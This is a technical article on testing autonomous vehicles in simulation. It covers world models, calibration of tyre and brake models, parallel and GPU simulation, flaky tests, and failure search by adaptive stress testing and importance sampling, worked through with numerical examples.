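In February 2026, Waymo announced a generative world model for testing its robotaxis. The Waymo World Model is based on Genie 3, a general-purpose world model that Google DeepMind trained on a large and varied collection of videos. Waymo trained it further to produce lidar data as well as camera images, in the same form as its cars' sensors. The company wanted to draw on general video because its fleet has never encountered some of the situations it would like to simulate, such as a tornado, a flooded cul-de-sac, a broken-down truck facing the wrong way or an elephant.

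Engineers can control a simulation by changing the car's driving actions, for instance to find out whether it could safely have continued instead of giving way. They can also edit the layout, including the road, the traffic lights and the behaviour of other road users. A written prompt lets them change the weather or time of day, or create a whole scene. They can start from a recorded drive or an ordinary dashcam video, which the model converts into the camera and lidar data that a Waymo car would have collected.

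Waymo claims that its model remains realistic when the simulated car takes a very different route from the recorded one, whereas reconstructions made with Gaussian splatting break down. It also says that a more efficient version can run longer scenes with far less computing. The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* pointed out that the announcement contained no benchmark results or independent evaluations. *Point as Skeleton* notes that the system is closed-source, so outsiders can't easily evaluate it themselves.

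The rarest scenes are the main appeal, but they are also the hardest to validate. Waymo could compare generated lidar data for an ordinary junction with real data recorded there, but it presumably has no lidar recording of a tornado. Waymo describes the dashcam conversions as its most realistic and factual simulations because they come from actual footage. That is plausible for the images, but a dashcam does not measure distance, so the model has to infer all the lidar data.

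Lambertenghi and colleagues say that, after announcements like Waymo's, researchers have reason to evaluate views from new positions, how other road users react, consistency over time and agreement between sensors. They add that the evaluation data should be separate from the data used to train the simulator or the driving software. Agreement between sensors matters because, if a cyclist is 20 metres away in the images but 30 in the lidar data, the car may fail for a reason that would rarely arise on the road.

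Without such an evaluation, the Waymo World Model is better suited to finding failures than to showing that the car is safe. If the simulated car drives into floodwater, engineers can investigate and perhaps repeat the test with real water on a closed track, but if it stops, they know only that it recognises generated floodwater.

*世界模型在自动驾驶应用，为什么卡在施工道路？*, a Chinese trade column (具身研习社, 2026), reports that Waymo recalled about 3,800 robotaxis in May 2026 because some could not avoid standing water, and 3,871 in June because some might drive into closed roadworks at speed. The column cautions against simply blaming the world model. This seems right, because a car might enter roadworks after failing to recognise the closure, or after recognising it but giving priority to avoiding something else. Still, Waymo could already generate simulated flooded streets in February, and this evidently did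 not ensure that its cars could handle standing water in May.

### The car's position and its computer

Localisation receives much less attention than perception. Of the 235 studies that Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed, only seven targeted localisation. The simulator has the car's exact position, so the simplest approach is to pass that to the planner. But a car 1.9 metres wide in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane has only 80 centimetres on each side, and a sideways error of 50 centimetres uses up most of that. A better model includes satellite signals that bounce off buildings and motion sensors that gradually drift. Even then, the simulated street usually matches the car's map perfectly, while a real street may have changed since it was mapped, for example because workers moved the lane markings.

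On a workstation, the simulator can pause the simulated traffic while the planner calculates its next move, which hides computing delays that hardware-in-the-loop tests reveal. The developer can measure these delays on the car's own computer and add them to the simulation. Adding the full range of delays is better than adding the average, because the slowest response may cause a crash.

### How one friction value reverses a verdict

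In the earlier wet-road example, a wrong tyre model reversed the verdict. Whether such an error matters depends partly on how far away the pedestrian is. Suppose a car travelling at 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second, is 20 metres from a pedestrian and takes 0.3 seconds to react. If it then brakes at a constant rate *a*, its stopping distance is

d = vt + v²/(2a),

where *v* is its speed and *t* its reaction time. The car covers 4.2 metres before it starts braking. If the simulated tyres allow a deceleration of 8 metres per second squared, it needs another 12.1 metres and stops after about 16, so it passes. If the real road allows only 5, it needs another 19.3 metres, or about 23.5 in total. It hits the pedestrian at about 21 km/h.

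On a level road, a car's maximum deceleration is roughly the friction coefficient times gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared. The two verdicts therefore come from friction coefficients of about 0.8 and 0.5, plausible values for a dry road and a wet one. The verdict changes at about 0.62, where the car can brake at 6.1 metres per second squared.

In many other scenarios, the same error doesn't change whether the car hits the pedestrian. If the pedestrian is 40 metres away, the car stops in time with either friction value. At 10 metres, it hits them with either value, at 36 km/h with one and 42 km/h with the other. The wrong value changes the outcome only when the pedestrian is between about 16 and 23.5 metres away. A developer who checks the simulator only in scenarios outside this range could conclude that the tyre model is good enough.

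Small errors can also combine. Suppose the real car can brake at 7 metres per second squared instead of 8. It stops after 17.9 metres and still passes. Suppose instead that the deceleration is 8, but the real brakes take 0.4 seconds to reach full force, while the simulated ones reach it instantly. The real car then stops after 19 metres and also passes. With both errors, it needs 20.7 metres and hits the pedestrian. Testing each part of the simulator separately would not have revealed the problem.

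### Calibration and the right level of fidelity

*Calibration* means adjusting a model until its results match physical measurements. For the tyres and brakes, engineers can brake the real car hard from a known speed on a wet track and record its speed and position throughout. They then look for values of friction and delay that reproduce the recordings. Lambertenghi and colleagues describe studies that calibrated other parts in similar ways, fitting a lidar model to measurements of road spray and a city traffic model to real traffic data.

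A model can match one measurement and still be wrong, because two wrong values can compensate for each other. Suppose a car's true reaction time is 0.3 seconds and its true deceleration is 5 metres per second squared, so it stops in 23.5 metres from 50 km/h. A model with a reaction time of 0.53 seconds and a deceleration of 6 gives the same distance. From 80 km/h, the real car needs 56 metres, but the model gives 53. Engineers should therefore measure at several speeds and on several surfaces, and reserve some measurements for checking the finished model.

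Developers should also keep the spread of the measurements, not just the average. Suppose repeated braking runs on a damp road give decelerations between 5.7 and 6.5. The car in the example passes at 6.5 and fails at 5.7, so calibration can't determine whether it passes. Lambertenghi and colleagues suggest that such a verdict may have to remain unresolved, and that developers can use these cases to decide where they need more measurements or physical tests.

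The fidelity each part of the simulation needs depends on the claim the test is meant to support. If the claim is that the planner merges safely into motorway traffic, the other drivers have to react realistically, but a list of objects may adequately replace camera images. If the claim is that the detector recognises people in dark coats at night, the images have to be accurate, but the pedestrians can follow a recording and the tyre model hardly matters. A claim about the complete car is more demanding, because an error in any part could affect the result.

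Lambertenghi and colleagues point out that better images may not change the car's behaviour. But a small timing error can reverse a test result near a braking threshold. For the pedestrian test, a day of braking runs on wet asphalt would probably be more useful than making the raindrops more realistic.

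## Running many tests in parallel

Once the virtual test environment is ready, a developer can run thousands of copies of it at once, because separate runs don't affect each other. One computer can test whether a self-driving car stops for a pedestrian on a wet street while another tests how it joins a dry motorway, and the two don't need to exchange any data. A single run is much harder to divide between computers. In a closed-loop test, the simulator can't compute the next camera image without first receiving the car's latest braking command.

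### How long a million tests take

Suppose a developer wants to test a car in one million scenarios of 20 seconds each. The table compares one simulator, 2,000 *workers* (computers, or shares of computers, that each run one simulator) and a physical track that operates day and night.

| Set-up | Calculation | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| One simulator at real speed | 1,000,000 × 20 seconds | 231 days |
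| 2,000 workers at twice real speed | 500 runs each × 10 seconds | 83 minutes |
| The same workers, with 30 seconds of start-up per run | 500 runs each × 40 seconds | 5.6 hours |
| One physical track, at 10 minutes per test | 1,000,000 × 10 minutes | 19 years |

Start-up accounts for three quarters of the 5.6 hours, so running the scenarios twice as fast would save only about 40 minutes. If each worker instead kept its simulator open for 50 scenarios at a time, the whole job would take 88 minutes. However, something left over from one run, such as a parked van that the simulator failed to remove, could affect the next. The developer should check that a sample of scenarios gives the same results in a freshly started simulator.

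Doubling the number of workers would halve the 5.6 hours, but even a million workers would need 40 seconds. Adding workers shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total computing. The developer still has to pay for the 2,000 workers' combined computing time of about 11,000 hours.

### Many simulators and one queue

The simpler way to run tests in parallel is to put the scenarios in a *job queue*. Each worker takes a scenario from the queue, runs it, stores the result and takes the next one. If a worker crashes, the queue gives its scenario to another worker, and workers that get short scenarios run more scenarios in total. The developer can use an ordinary simulator and the same driving software that will run in the car.

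Toolmakers were already selling parallel simulation as a cloud service in 2019, when a representative of Cognata told SAE International that the cloud offered "near-infinite scaling". But the computing budget usually runs out before the cloud's capacity does. In *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023) used five combinations of simulator and driving software, with average run times between 1 and 12 minutes. They ran one combination 10,000 times at 5.6 minutes per run, which adds up to 39 days of computing. They dropped the 12-minute combination from later experiments because it took too much computing time.

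Copies of a simulator on the same machine also slow each other down. *JaxNaviSim* (2026), which presents a ship simulator, tests an older simulator that runs on ordinary processors. One copy ran 207 steps per second, each moving one ship through a fraction of its voyage. Together, 32 copies ran 3,153 steps per second, only about 15 times as many, with little gain beyond 16 copies.

### Thousands of worlds on one graphics processor

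The other design runs thousands of simulated worlds together in a single program on a graphics processor (GPU), a chip that can perform the same operation on many numbers at once. The program stores each property of the tested cars, such as speed or position, in one list that covers every world. At each step it applies the brakes in every world, then moves every car, then checks every world for collisions.

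Using a GPU saves time only when it simulates many worlds at once. *IR-SIM* (2026) reports that, in tests of a simulator for small robots, one CPU core took 0.19 milliseconds to advance a world containing a single robot. A GPU took 1.9 to 3.0 milliseconds because it spent most of that time launching calculations and moving data. With thousands of worlds, the program can spread that overhead across them.

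Isaac Gym introduced large-scale GPU simulation to robot learning in 2021, and Isaac Lab is one of its successors. *GPUSimBench* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) compared Isaac Lab with six other simulators on one consumer GPU. For driving, *GPUDrive* (Kazemkhani, Pandya and colleagues, 2024) passed a million steps per second using simplified vehicles, which the earlier simulator Waymax also uses. Two newer driving simulators calculate more at each step. *SceneFactory* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) added tyres and suspension, and *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (Rowe, Girgis and colleagues, 2026) added camera images with a simulator called Gigapixel.

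| Simulator | What it simulates | Hardware | Steps per second | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JaxNaviSim | One controlled ship in each of 4,096 worlds | One H100 GPU | 9.2 million | *JaxNaviSim* |
| Genesis | A robot arm in each of 131,072 worlds | One RTX 5070 GPU | 11.1 million | Zhang and colleagues |
| Isaac Lab | A robot arm in each of 32,768 worlds | One RTX 5070 GPU | 1.9 million | Zhang and colleagues |
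| Gigapixel | Cars with simple camera images | One A100 GPU | 50,000 | Rowe and colleagues |
| SceneFactory | 16 cars with tyres and suspension in each of 256 worlds | One GPU | 19,250 | Zhu and colleagues |
| GPUDrive | Cars with simplified motion | One GPU | Over 1 million | Kazemkhani and colleagues |

These figures can't be used to rank the simulators, because a step involves different work in each. A simulator can also be fast on one task and slow on another. In the GPUSimBench tests, Genesis was six times as fast as Isaac Lab with the robot arm, but Isaac Lab was 21 times as fast as Genesis with a stack of 27 falling cubes, which involves many more collisions.

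Headline figures can also leave out work that a test needs. At 9.2 million steps per second, JaxNaviSim is about 2,900 times as fast as the 32 copies of the older simulator. When it also generated all of the ship controller's observations and checked for collisions, the rate fell to 1.28 million, or about 405 times as fast. *SceneFactory* provides a more controlled comparison because the GPU and the physics calculations stayed the same. Advancing the cars together made that simulation up to 127 times as fast.

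If each of the million 20-second scenarios contains 16 controlled cars and has ten steps per second, simulating every car requires 3.2 billion steps. That would take 53 minutes at GPUDrive's million steps per second and 46 hours at SceneFactory's rate.

The slower simulator may be worth using if the test depends on how the car handles. Zhu and colleagues trained driving policies (learned rules for choosing actions) in both kinds of simulation. Policies trained with tyres and suspension succeeded 99.5% of the time when moved to a simplified vehicle model, but policies trained on the simplified model succeeded only 47.3% of the time with the fuller physics. A pass with simplified vehicles could therefore easily give false confidence. But SceneFactory's roads are flat, and each world has a single friction value, so there are no wet patches. The researchers also fitted the car to another simulator's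 vehicle model, not to measurements of a real car.

The system under test must also run fast enough to keep up with the simulator. A small neural network can choose actions for thousands of cars in one calculation, but the complete software of a driverless car, with its many separate programs, usually can't. A developer could sensibly use both designs, first testing a planner in a million simple worlds and then queuing the doubtful scenarios for detailed simulators that run the complete software.

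### What limits the speed-up

Generating sensor data often takes the most computation. Rowe and colleagues say that driving simulators without images exceed hundreds of thousands of steps per second, compared with Gigapixel's 50,000. Gigapixel is slower even though its images are crude, with cars and pedestrians drawn as boxes and traffic lights as small spheres. Such images can be enough for learning to plan a route through traffic, but not for testing whether a detector recognises a person in a dark coat. When the researchers connected a large driving model, running it took longer than rendering the images, so faster graphics would have helped little. *CRESSim-Neo* (2026), which describes a simulator for surgical robots, reports that adding worlds stops helping when physics, images, sensing or GPU memory reaches its limit, and that the task determines which does so first.

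Slow runs affect the two designs differently. If one of 4,096 worlds on a GPU runs for 60 seconds and the others finish after 20, two thirds of the computation is wasted unless the program loads new scenarios into the finished worlds. Some GPU simulators also reserve the same amount of memory for every world, even those where little happens. A queue works better when run times vary, but a simulator that freezes near the end can still delay the final report by hours. A time limit prevents this. The developer should still examine runs that reach the limit, because the cause may be a car that never set off.

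Storage can be a problem even with fast simulators. Suppose a full recording of one run takes 500 megabytes. A million recordings would take 500 terabytes, and finishing the runs in 83 minutes would mean writing 100 gigabytes every second. The developer could save only the scenario, the settings and the result, then rerun the failures to recreate the images. But this works only if the rerun reproduces the failure. It is safer to hold each recording in memory until the run ends and save it only if the car fails or comes close to failing.

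If 1 run in 1,000 fails, a million runs produce 1,000 failures, which would take an engineer 250 hours to review at 15 minutes each. Software can group similar failures, so that the engineer starts with one example from each group, and it can also shorten the examples. *Delta debugging* removes parts of a failing test and reruns it to find out which parts are needed to reproduce the failure. Valle, Ali and Arrieta (2026), in *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions*, applied this to a lift controller, whose tests can contain a whole day of passenger arrivals, and to a small wheeled robot. They had to run the shortened tests repeatedly, because a failure may disappear from a single run by chance. The shortened tests often reproduced the failure more reliably than the originals.

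Physical equipment imposes a firmer limit. A test bench with a real brake system can't run at twice real speed, because the brake fluid can't build pressure any faster. One bench would need 231 days to run the million scenarios, and 20 benches almost 12 days. Developers therefore have to select a much smaller set for hardware-in-the-loop testing. A single bench could run 10,000 of the scenarios in about 56 hours, excluding start-up.

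### Identical tests with different results

Rerunning a test to recreate a failure only works if the simulator is repeatable. Simulators generate random numbers for things like sensor noise and the behaviour of other drivers from a starting number called a *seed*. The same seed gives the same sequence, so the developer should save it with every result. Each scenario should have its own seed. If all 2,000 workers start with the same seed, they may produce the same noise 2,000 times. If the seed depends on the worker, a scenario may turn out differently when another worker runs it.

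Tests with the same seed can still differ in timing. If the simulated traffic keeps moving while the driving software calculates, the car reacts later on a busy computer than on an idle one. This is a particular problem when many tests share a machine. Pausing the traffic during the calculation and adding the car's measured computing delays, as described earlier, solves it.

The order of calculations can also matter, because computers round numbers. In a common number format, 100,000,000 + 1 rounds back to 100,000,000, so adding 1 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, while subtracting first gives 1. GPUs divide calculations among many small processors, which can finish in a different order each time. Most of the resulting errors are tiny, but a collision can magnify them.

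Zhang and colleagues tested whether identical worlds simulated in parallel give identical results. In each world, a steel ball rolled down a ramp into a stack of 27 wooden cubes, each 2 centimetres wide. They fixed the seeds, turned off all deliberate randomness and ran 16 worlds at once. After five seconds, corresponding cubes in two of Isaac Lab's worlds were on average 4.2 centimetres apart, although repeating the batch gave the same set of results. In MuJoCo Warp, results differed both between worlds in a batch and between repeated batches. Two other simulators, Genesis and MJX, showed no measurable difference of either kind. The test covered one task on one GPU, so developers should repeat it on their own equipment.

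A repeatable simulator can still be wrong. ManiSkill's worlds diverged even more than Isaac Lab's, yet its results were the closest to those of a real ball and real cubes. Lambertenghi and colleagues note that instability is a separate problem from the reality gap, though it makes the gap harder to measure.

Unstable results are common in driving simulators too. In *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin ran 220 scenarios in CARLA ten times each with the same driving software. In 96 of them (43.6%), the rules the car broke, or how often it broke them, varied between runs. In one motorway scenario, another car sometimes accelerated past the tested car and cut in, causing a severe collision. In other runs it stayed behind, and the tested car recovered from a milder collision and finished the route.

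That example also shows why 43.6% overstates how often a pass became a failure. Osikowicz and colleagues counted a scenario as unstable if the car had one collision in one run and two in another, even though it failed both times. However, the number of collisions with other vehicles, which is among the most important safety results, varied more between runs than the number of any other violation except driving much slower than the surrounding traffic. In the simpler simulator MetaDrive, only 3 of 1,000 scenarios were unstable, but the driving software and scenarios also differed, so the simulator may not fully explain the lower number.

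In 217 of the 220 CARLA scenarios, repeated runs began to diverge within the first three sets of sensor data, which suggests that the cause is how the simulator sets up a scenario. Fixing the start-up could make many of the tests repeatable. That version's collision detector also has a known fault, so some of the disagreement may come from the scoring.

Amini and colleagues directly counted changes between pass and fail, again with ten runs per test. For the least stable rule in each of their five set-ups, the verdict changed between runs in 1%, 6%, 16%, 40% and 74% of the tests. The 1% came from a car keeping to its lane on an empty road. They watched recordings of 40 unstable tests and saw something physically impossible in only one, where a street disappeared. In the others, the car lost control or behaved slightly differently around other vehicles, so discarding unstable tests could discard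 real faults.

Sometimes the variation comes from the system under test. The lift controller that Valle and colleagues studied uses a randomised method to assign lifts, so it can make different choices in identical situations even though its simulator is repeatable. Real passengers would experience that variation, so the tests should include it.

### A procedure for rerunning tests

A developer who gets unstable results needs to know whether the simulator or the system caused them, and how often the system fails. The procedure below starts from the advice of Osikowicz and colleagues and adds steps for large batches.

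1. Before the main tests, run at least 30 varied scenarios ten times each with fixed seeds. At 5 minutes per run, this takes 25 hours on one machine. Use the same computers, with the same load, as in the main tests, because an idle machine may hide timing problems.
2. If results differ, find the first moment at which two runs diverge. Fix the simulator where possible and repeat the check.
3. Run every scenario once, and save its seed and the versions of all the software.
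4. Rerun every failure and near miss ten times with the same seed, along with a random sample of the passes. Then rerun the unstable ones with new seeds, to estimate how often the situation leads to a failure when the noise and traffic vary.
5. Report the fraction of runs that failed. A majority vote would turn 3 collisions in 10 runs into a pass.

Step 4 includes a sample of passes because a scenario that fails 10% of the time will pass a single run 90% of the time. Even ten runs have a 35% chance of missing the failure (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35), and getting that below 5% takes 29 runs. In experiments by Amini and colleagues, testing 1,000 scenarios once each revealed 19 in which one driving system came too close to another vehicle. A search of the same size that ran each scenario ten times and kept the worst result found 66.

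Running the full million scenarios once takes 5.6 hours on the 2,000 workers, including start-up, so rerunning them all ten times would take 56 hours. Rerunning only 1,000 failures and 10,000 passes ten times each would take 37 minutes. Amini and colleagues also trained classifiers that predict from a single run whether a test's scores are likely to vary, which could help the developer choose which passes to rerun. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) discusses another option, which is to run the test in two simulators and place more trust in results on which they agree. This requires building every scenario twice.

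### More runs with little more evidence

The number of runs is a poor measure of how much a developer has learned. In the earlier friction example, a car travelling at 50 km/h on a wet road needed about 23.5 metres to stop. It would pass 10,000 tests with the pedestrian between 30 and 40 metres away, because it would have enough room to stop in every one, but a single test at 23 metres would reveal a collision.

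Near-duplicates can also make a failure rate seem much more certain than it is. Suppose the million scenarios consist of 1,000 streets, each with 1,000 slightly different levels of rain, and the car never fails. By the 3/r rule from the mileage calculation, a million independent passes would put the failure rate below about 1 in 333,000 with 95% confidence. But if the rain never affects the verdict, the developer has tested only 1,000 different situations, and the upper limit is about 1 in 333. Even this limit applies only to streets like those in the sample, and more runs would not correct an error in the simulator. The developer would learn more by using some of the million runs to test new streets or scenarios whose outcome is in doubt.

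## Searching for failures instead of waiting for them

The most informative scenarios are those with uncertain outcomes, but developers rarely know in advance which those are. The simplest approach is *Monte Carlo sampling*, in which a program draws scenarios at random, roughly as often as they occur on the road, and counts the failures. This wastes most runs when failures are rare.

Suppose a car fails in a fraction *p* of such runs. After *N* independent runs, the standard error (the typical distance between the estimated failure rate and the true one) is √(p(1 − p)/N). As a fraction of *p*, that is

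√((1 − p)/(pN)) ≈ 1/√(pN).

If *p* is one in a million, an error of 10% requires *pN* to equal 100, so *N* is 100 million runs. The 2,000 workers in the earlier example would need about six days to complete them if the simulators started instantly, and 23 days with 30 seconds of start-up per run. About 100 runs would end in failure, and engineers would learn very little from the rest. Even a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure takes 3 million runs.

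Developers can find failures much more effectively by steering simulation runs towards dangerous situations than by waiting for failures to occur. Guided search and adaptive stress testing produce examples of failures for engineers to study. Importance sampling estimates how often failures occur.

### Following a danger score

A pass or fail verdict doesn't show how close a run came to failing. In the earlier example, a car travelling at 50 km/h on a wet road needs about 23.5 metres to stop. It passes whether the pedestrian is 40 or 30 metres away, but it has 16.5 metres to spare in the first run and only 6.5 in the second. The smallest distance between the car and another road user can therefore serve as a *danger score*. A program that keeps moving the pedestrian in whichever direction reduces that distance will soon find a collision.

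Real scenarios have many settings, and the program doesn't know beforehand how each one affects the result. MazraehKhatiri (2026), in *Simulation-Based Testing and Runtime Monitoring for Autonomous Robotic Systems*, describes a search tool for drones called Surrealist, which works as follows:

1. Simulate a starting scenario and calculate its score.
2. Choose one kind of change, such as moving an obstacle sideways. Simulate one version with the obstacle 4 metres to the left and another with it 4 metres to the right.
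3. Keep the more dangerous version if it beats the best scenario so far. After several improvements in the same direction, double the step. If neither version is better, halve it.
4. When this kind of change stops helping or has used its share of the simulations, try another, such as rotating or resizing the obstacle.
5. Stop when the budget runs out or no change helps.

The score is −(D + 2m), where *m* is the drone's smallest distance to any obstacle and *D* is its smallest total distance to all of them at any point on the flight. Higher scores mean more danger. *D* is useful when one obstacle is already near the route and another is far away. Moving the distant one closer doesn't change *m* at first, but it reduces *D*, so the score still rises and guides the search.

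In one experiment, a simulated drone flew safely around an obstacle the size of a small building, with 3.36 metres to spare. The testing tool Surrealist then added a second obstacle and searched for a dangerous place to put it. It simulated each version of the scenario ten times, since the outcome can differ between runs, and needed an average of 37 versions to reduce the closest approach to zero. Across ten repetitions of the search, the drone crashed in 25% of runs of the final scenario and came within 1.5 metres of an obstacle in 84%. The drone seemed to hesitate over which way to go, which exposed a fault in its navigation software. However, MazraehKhatiri compared the result only with the starting scenario, not with an equally large random search, so the experiment doesn't show how much guiding the search helped.

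This kind of search can also get stuck. If every small change makes a scenario safer, the program stops, even if a much worse scenario exists elsewhere. Starting from several different scenarios makes this less likely. The choice of score also matters. A score based only on distance would treat a car creeping past a parked van with 30 centimetres to spare as close to failure, though the car may be driving well.

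A search can also start from a near miss. *Testing and Evaluation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Stocco, 2026) describes a method that looks through a test the system passed for moments when another road user came dangerously close. It cuts the scenario down to those moments and alters the traffic there, which avoids simulating several minutes of uneventful driving each time.

Developers can reuse the failures they find as a benchmark, with some caution. The robotics company ANYbotics used Surrealist to build difficult tests for its four-legged robot. One navigation algorithm completed 40.3% of the missions and an improved one completed 71.2%. If the search chose tests that exposed the first algorithm's weaknesses, the comparison overstates the improvement, because the second algorithm may have weaknesses that the tests don't cover.

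### Looking for the most likely failure

A search guided only by a danger score can find useless failures. If it controls the other drivers, it can easily cause a crash by making an oncoming car swerve into the tested car's lane at the last moment. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) use this example in *Adaptive Stress Testing* to explain why a search should also consider probability. Their method, *adaptive stress testing*, looks for the most likely sequence of events that ends in failure.

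The search controls the *disturbances*, which are the uncertain parts of the environment, such as gusts of wind, sensor noise or a pedestrian's next step. A model based on data or expert judgement gives the probability of each disturbance in the current situation. The search then tries to maximise

p(x₀ | s₀) × p(x₁ | s₁) × … × p(xₙ | sₙ),

where xₜ is the disturbance at step *t* and sₜ is the state of the simulation at that step, on the condition that the run ends in failure.

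The program learns which disturbances to choose through *reinforcement learning*, which is trial and error with numerical rewards. At each step, its reward is the logarithm of the disturbance's probability. At the end, it receives a large bonus if the system failed, or a penalty equal to the distance by which the system avoided failure. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the most likely failure gives the highest total reward if the bonus is large enough.

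Suppose the car hits the pedestrian in two simulated sequences. The first requires heavy rain, which has a 1 in 10 chance, and a pedestrian who hesitates in the road, which has a 1 in 100 chance. Their combined probability is 1 in 1,000, and its logarithm is −6.9. The second requires a swerve with a probability of 1 in 10 million, whose logarithm is −16.1. Both sequences earn the same bonus, so the first gets a higher total score.

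Lee and colleagues applied the method to prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft is too close. They counted a failure when two aircraft came within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The US aviation regulator had supplied the software in a form that hid its internal state, so the search couldn't save a promising moment and return to it. The researchers therefore had the search choose random seeds instead of choosing disturbances directly. Replaying the same seeds recreated the flight up to that moment, and the search could then try a different continuation. It built a tree of these choices and spent more runs on the branches with the highest rewards, a technique called *Monte Carlo tree search*.

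The team searched 100 encounters between two aircraft, running 2,000 iterations on each, and found a failure in 18. In several of these, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds that the simulated pilot took to respond, so a pilot the system had told to climb began climbing from below the other aircraft.

The 18% is the search's success rate, not the risk of a near-collision. In ordinary simulations of almost six million encounters from the same statistical model, another version of ACAS X had a near-collision in about one in 5,700. For the 82 encounters in which the search found no near-collision, Lee and colleagues couldn't tell whether none was possible or the search had missed one.

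Some of the failures were also implausible. In one, an aircraft turned unusually sharply while the other happened to be descending fast. In others, the pilot first did the opposite of what the system had instructed. The most likely failure in a given encounter can still be extremely unlikely, and the accuracy of the ranking depends on the accuracy of the probability model.

The same researchers developed a version for comparing two systems. It runs both with the same seeds and rewards the search when one fails and the other doesn't. They used it to compare ACAS X with its predecessor, and a developer could also use it after a software update. Unlike a regression suite, this search can find new scenarios that the update has made worse.

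*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) extended the method to cars. In its tests, a neural network trained by reinforcement learning was more efficient than tree search and found failures that were more likely to occur. Moss, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems*, tested software that predicts an aircraft's path. Their search found more failures than the baseline methods did, and those failures were more likely to occur.

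### Making failures common and correcting for it

A tester who knows the most likely failure still doesn't know the overall failure rate, because thousands of less likely failures may together be more probable. *Importance sampling* can estimate that rate. The tester changes the probabilities so that dangerous events happen often, then corrects each run's result for the change.

Suppose a pedestrian steps out in 1 of every 1,000 ordinary runs, and the tester makes it happen in half of them. Each run with a pedestrian then represents only 0.001/0.5 = 0.002 ordinary runs, so a collision in it counts as 0.002 of a collision. In general, the estimated failure rate is

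p̂ = (1/N) Σ I(xᵢ) · p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ),

where xᵢ stands for all the random events in run *i*, and I(xᵢ) is 1 if the run fails and 0 if it passes. Here p(xᵢ) is the probability of those events in ordinary traffic, and q(xᵢ) is their probability in the altered simulation. The ratio p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ) is the run's *weight*. The estimate is correct on average as long as the altered simulation can produce every failure that ordinary traffic can.

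In the ideal case, every failure has the same weight. Suppose the true failure rate is again one in a million, and the altered simulation makes the car fail in 10% of runs. Each failure must then have a weight of 0.00001, because 0.1 × 0.00001 is one in a million. The only remaining uncertainty is in the 10%, so the relative standard error is

√((1 − 0.1)/(0.1N)) = √(9/N).

The relative standard error reaches 10% after 900 runs, about 90 of which fail. Matching that precision with ordinary runs would take 100 million of them. At 10 seconds per run, a single simulator could finish the 900 runs in two and a half hours.

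Real cases are less favourable because the weights vary, and a few heavily weighted failures can dominate the estimate. A badly chosen distribution can also give a precise but wrong answer. Suppose half of the car's failures involve pedestrians and half involve lorries that drop their loads, so each kind occurs in 5 of every 10 million ordinary runs. The tester thinks only of pedestrians, so in the altered simulation pedestrian failures occur in 10% of runs, with a weight of 0.000005 each, while lorry failures remain as rare as before.

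A batch of 900 runs has about a 1 in 2,200 chance of including a lorry failure. The tester will therefore almost certainly report a failure rate of 0.5 in a million, with a standard error of about 10%. That is half the true rate, and nothing in the results will show the error. If a lorry failure does occur, its weight is about 1, and the estimate jumps to roughly 1 in 900, which is more than 1,000 times too high. If the tester has left lorries out of the simulation, no number of runs will correct the estimate.

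Testers can reduce this risk by first running broad searches from many starting points, to learn which kinds of failure the altered simulation must include. They should also check how much of the estimate comes from the few largest weights. If a single weight dominates, that is a clear sign that the estimate is unreliable, but the simulation may still be missing some kinds of failure even when the weights are evenly spread.

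### Training the traffic to be dangerous

Choosing the altered probabilities by hand is difficult when dozens of simulated drivers each make several decisions per second. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, trained neural networks to choose them. Their simulated drivers mostly behave like ordinary drivers, but perform a dangerous manoeuvre at selected moments. Importance weights correct for how rarely real drivers do this.

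Ordinary reinforcement learning works poorly here because most traffic is uneventful, so the network gets very few useful examples. Feng and colleagues removed the uneventful moments from the training data. Mcity, the University of Michigan's vehicle-testing centre, gives the example of keeping a moment when another driver runs a red light but discarding the long stretches in which everyone behaves as expected.

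In a vehicle-in-the-loop test, the researchers tested a real car running Autoware, an open-source driving system, among simulated traffic on a highway test track and an urban one. They reported that the trained traffic made evaluation 1,000 to 100,000 times as efficient. At those rates, an estimate that needs 100 million ordinary runs would need 1,000 to 100,000 runs with the trained traffic.

The speedup is impressive, but it doesn't reduce model error. If the traffic model underestimates how often real drivers run red lights, the faster method gives the same wrong answer as the slower one.

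Later researchers have built on the idea. *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) used dense reinforcement learning to create adaptive test environments. *A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation* (2026) cites the approach as evidence that learning methods can expose failures, but notes that reinforcement learning often suffers from sparse rewards. It proposes mapping the risk around the car to give the program feedback throughout the run, not only when something goes wrong.

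### Screening drone tests before simulating them

A developer can also avoid some simulator runs by predicting their results. A *surrogate model* is an approximation of the simulator that needs less computation, and a search can use it to discard unpromising scenarios. In *Symmetry-Aware Surrogate-Assisted Testing of UAVs*, Shrinah, Bennett and Eder (2026) trained a small neural network to predict how close a drone will come to two obstacles, given their size, position and rotation. They tested PX4-Avoidance, which steers drones around obstacles.

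The researchers first simulated 2,716 random scenarios on one straight flight path. In 265 of them, or about 10%, the drone came within 1.5 metres of an obstacle, which they counted as a critical result. They trained the network on 80% of the scenarios and checked it on the rest. For a new flight, their program shifted and rotated part of the route to line up with the original path, so they could use the same network without retraining it.

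The program then generated batches of random obstacles and kept those with the smallest predicted distances. After 100 rounds, it used another 100 to replace some of them with more varied layouts that the network still predicted to be critical. It ran only the final selection in the full simulator. Across three flight missions, 375 of the 900 simulations allowed (42%) were critical.

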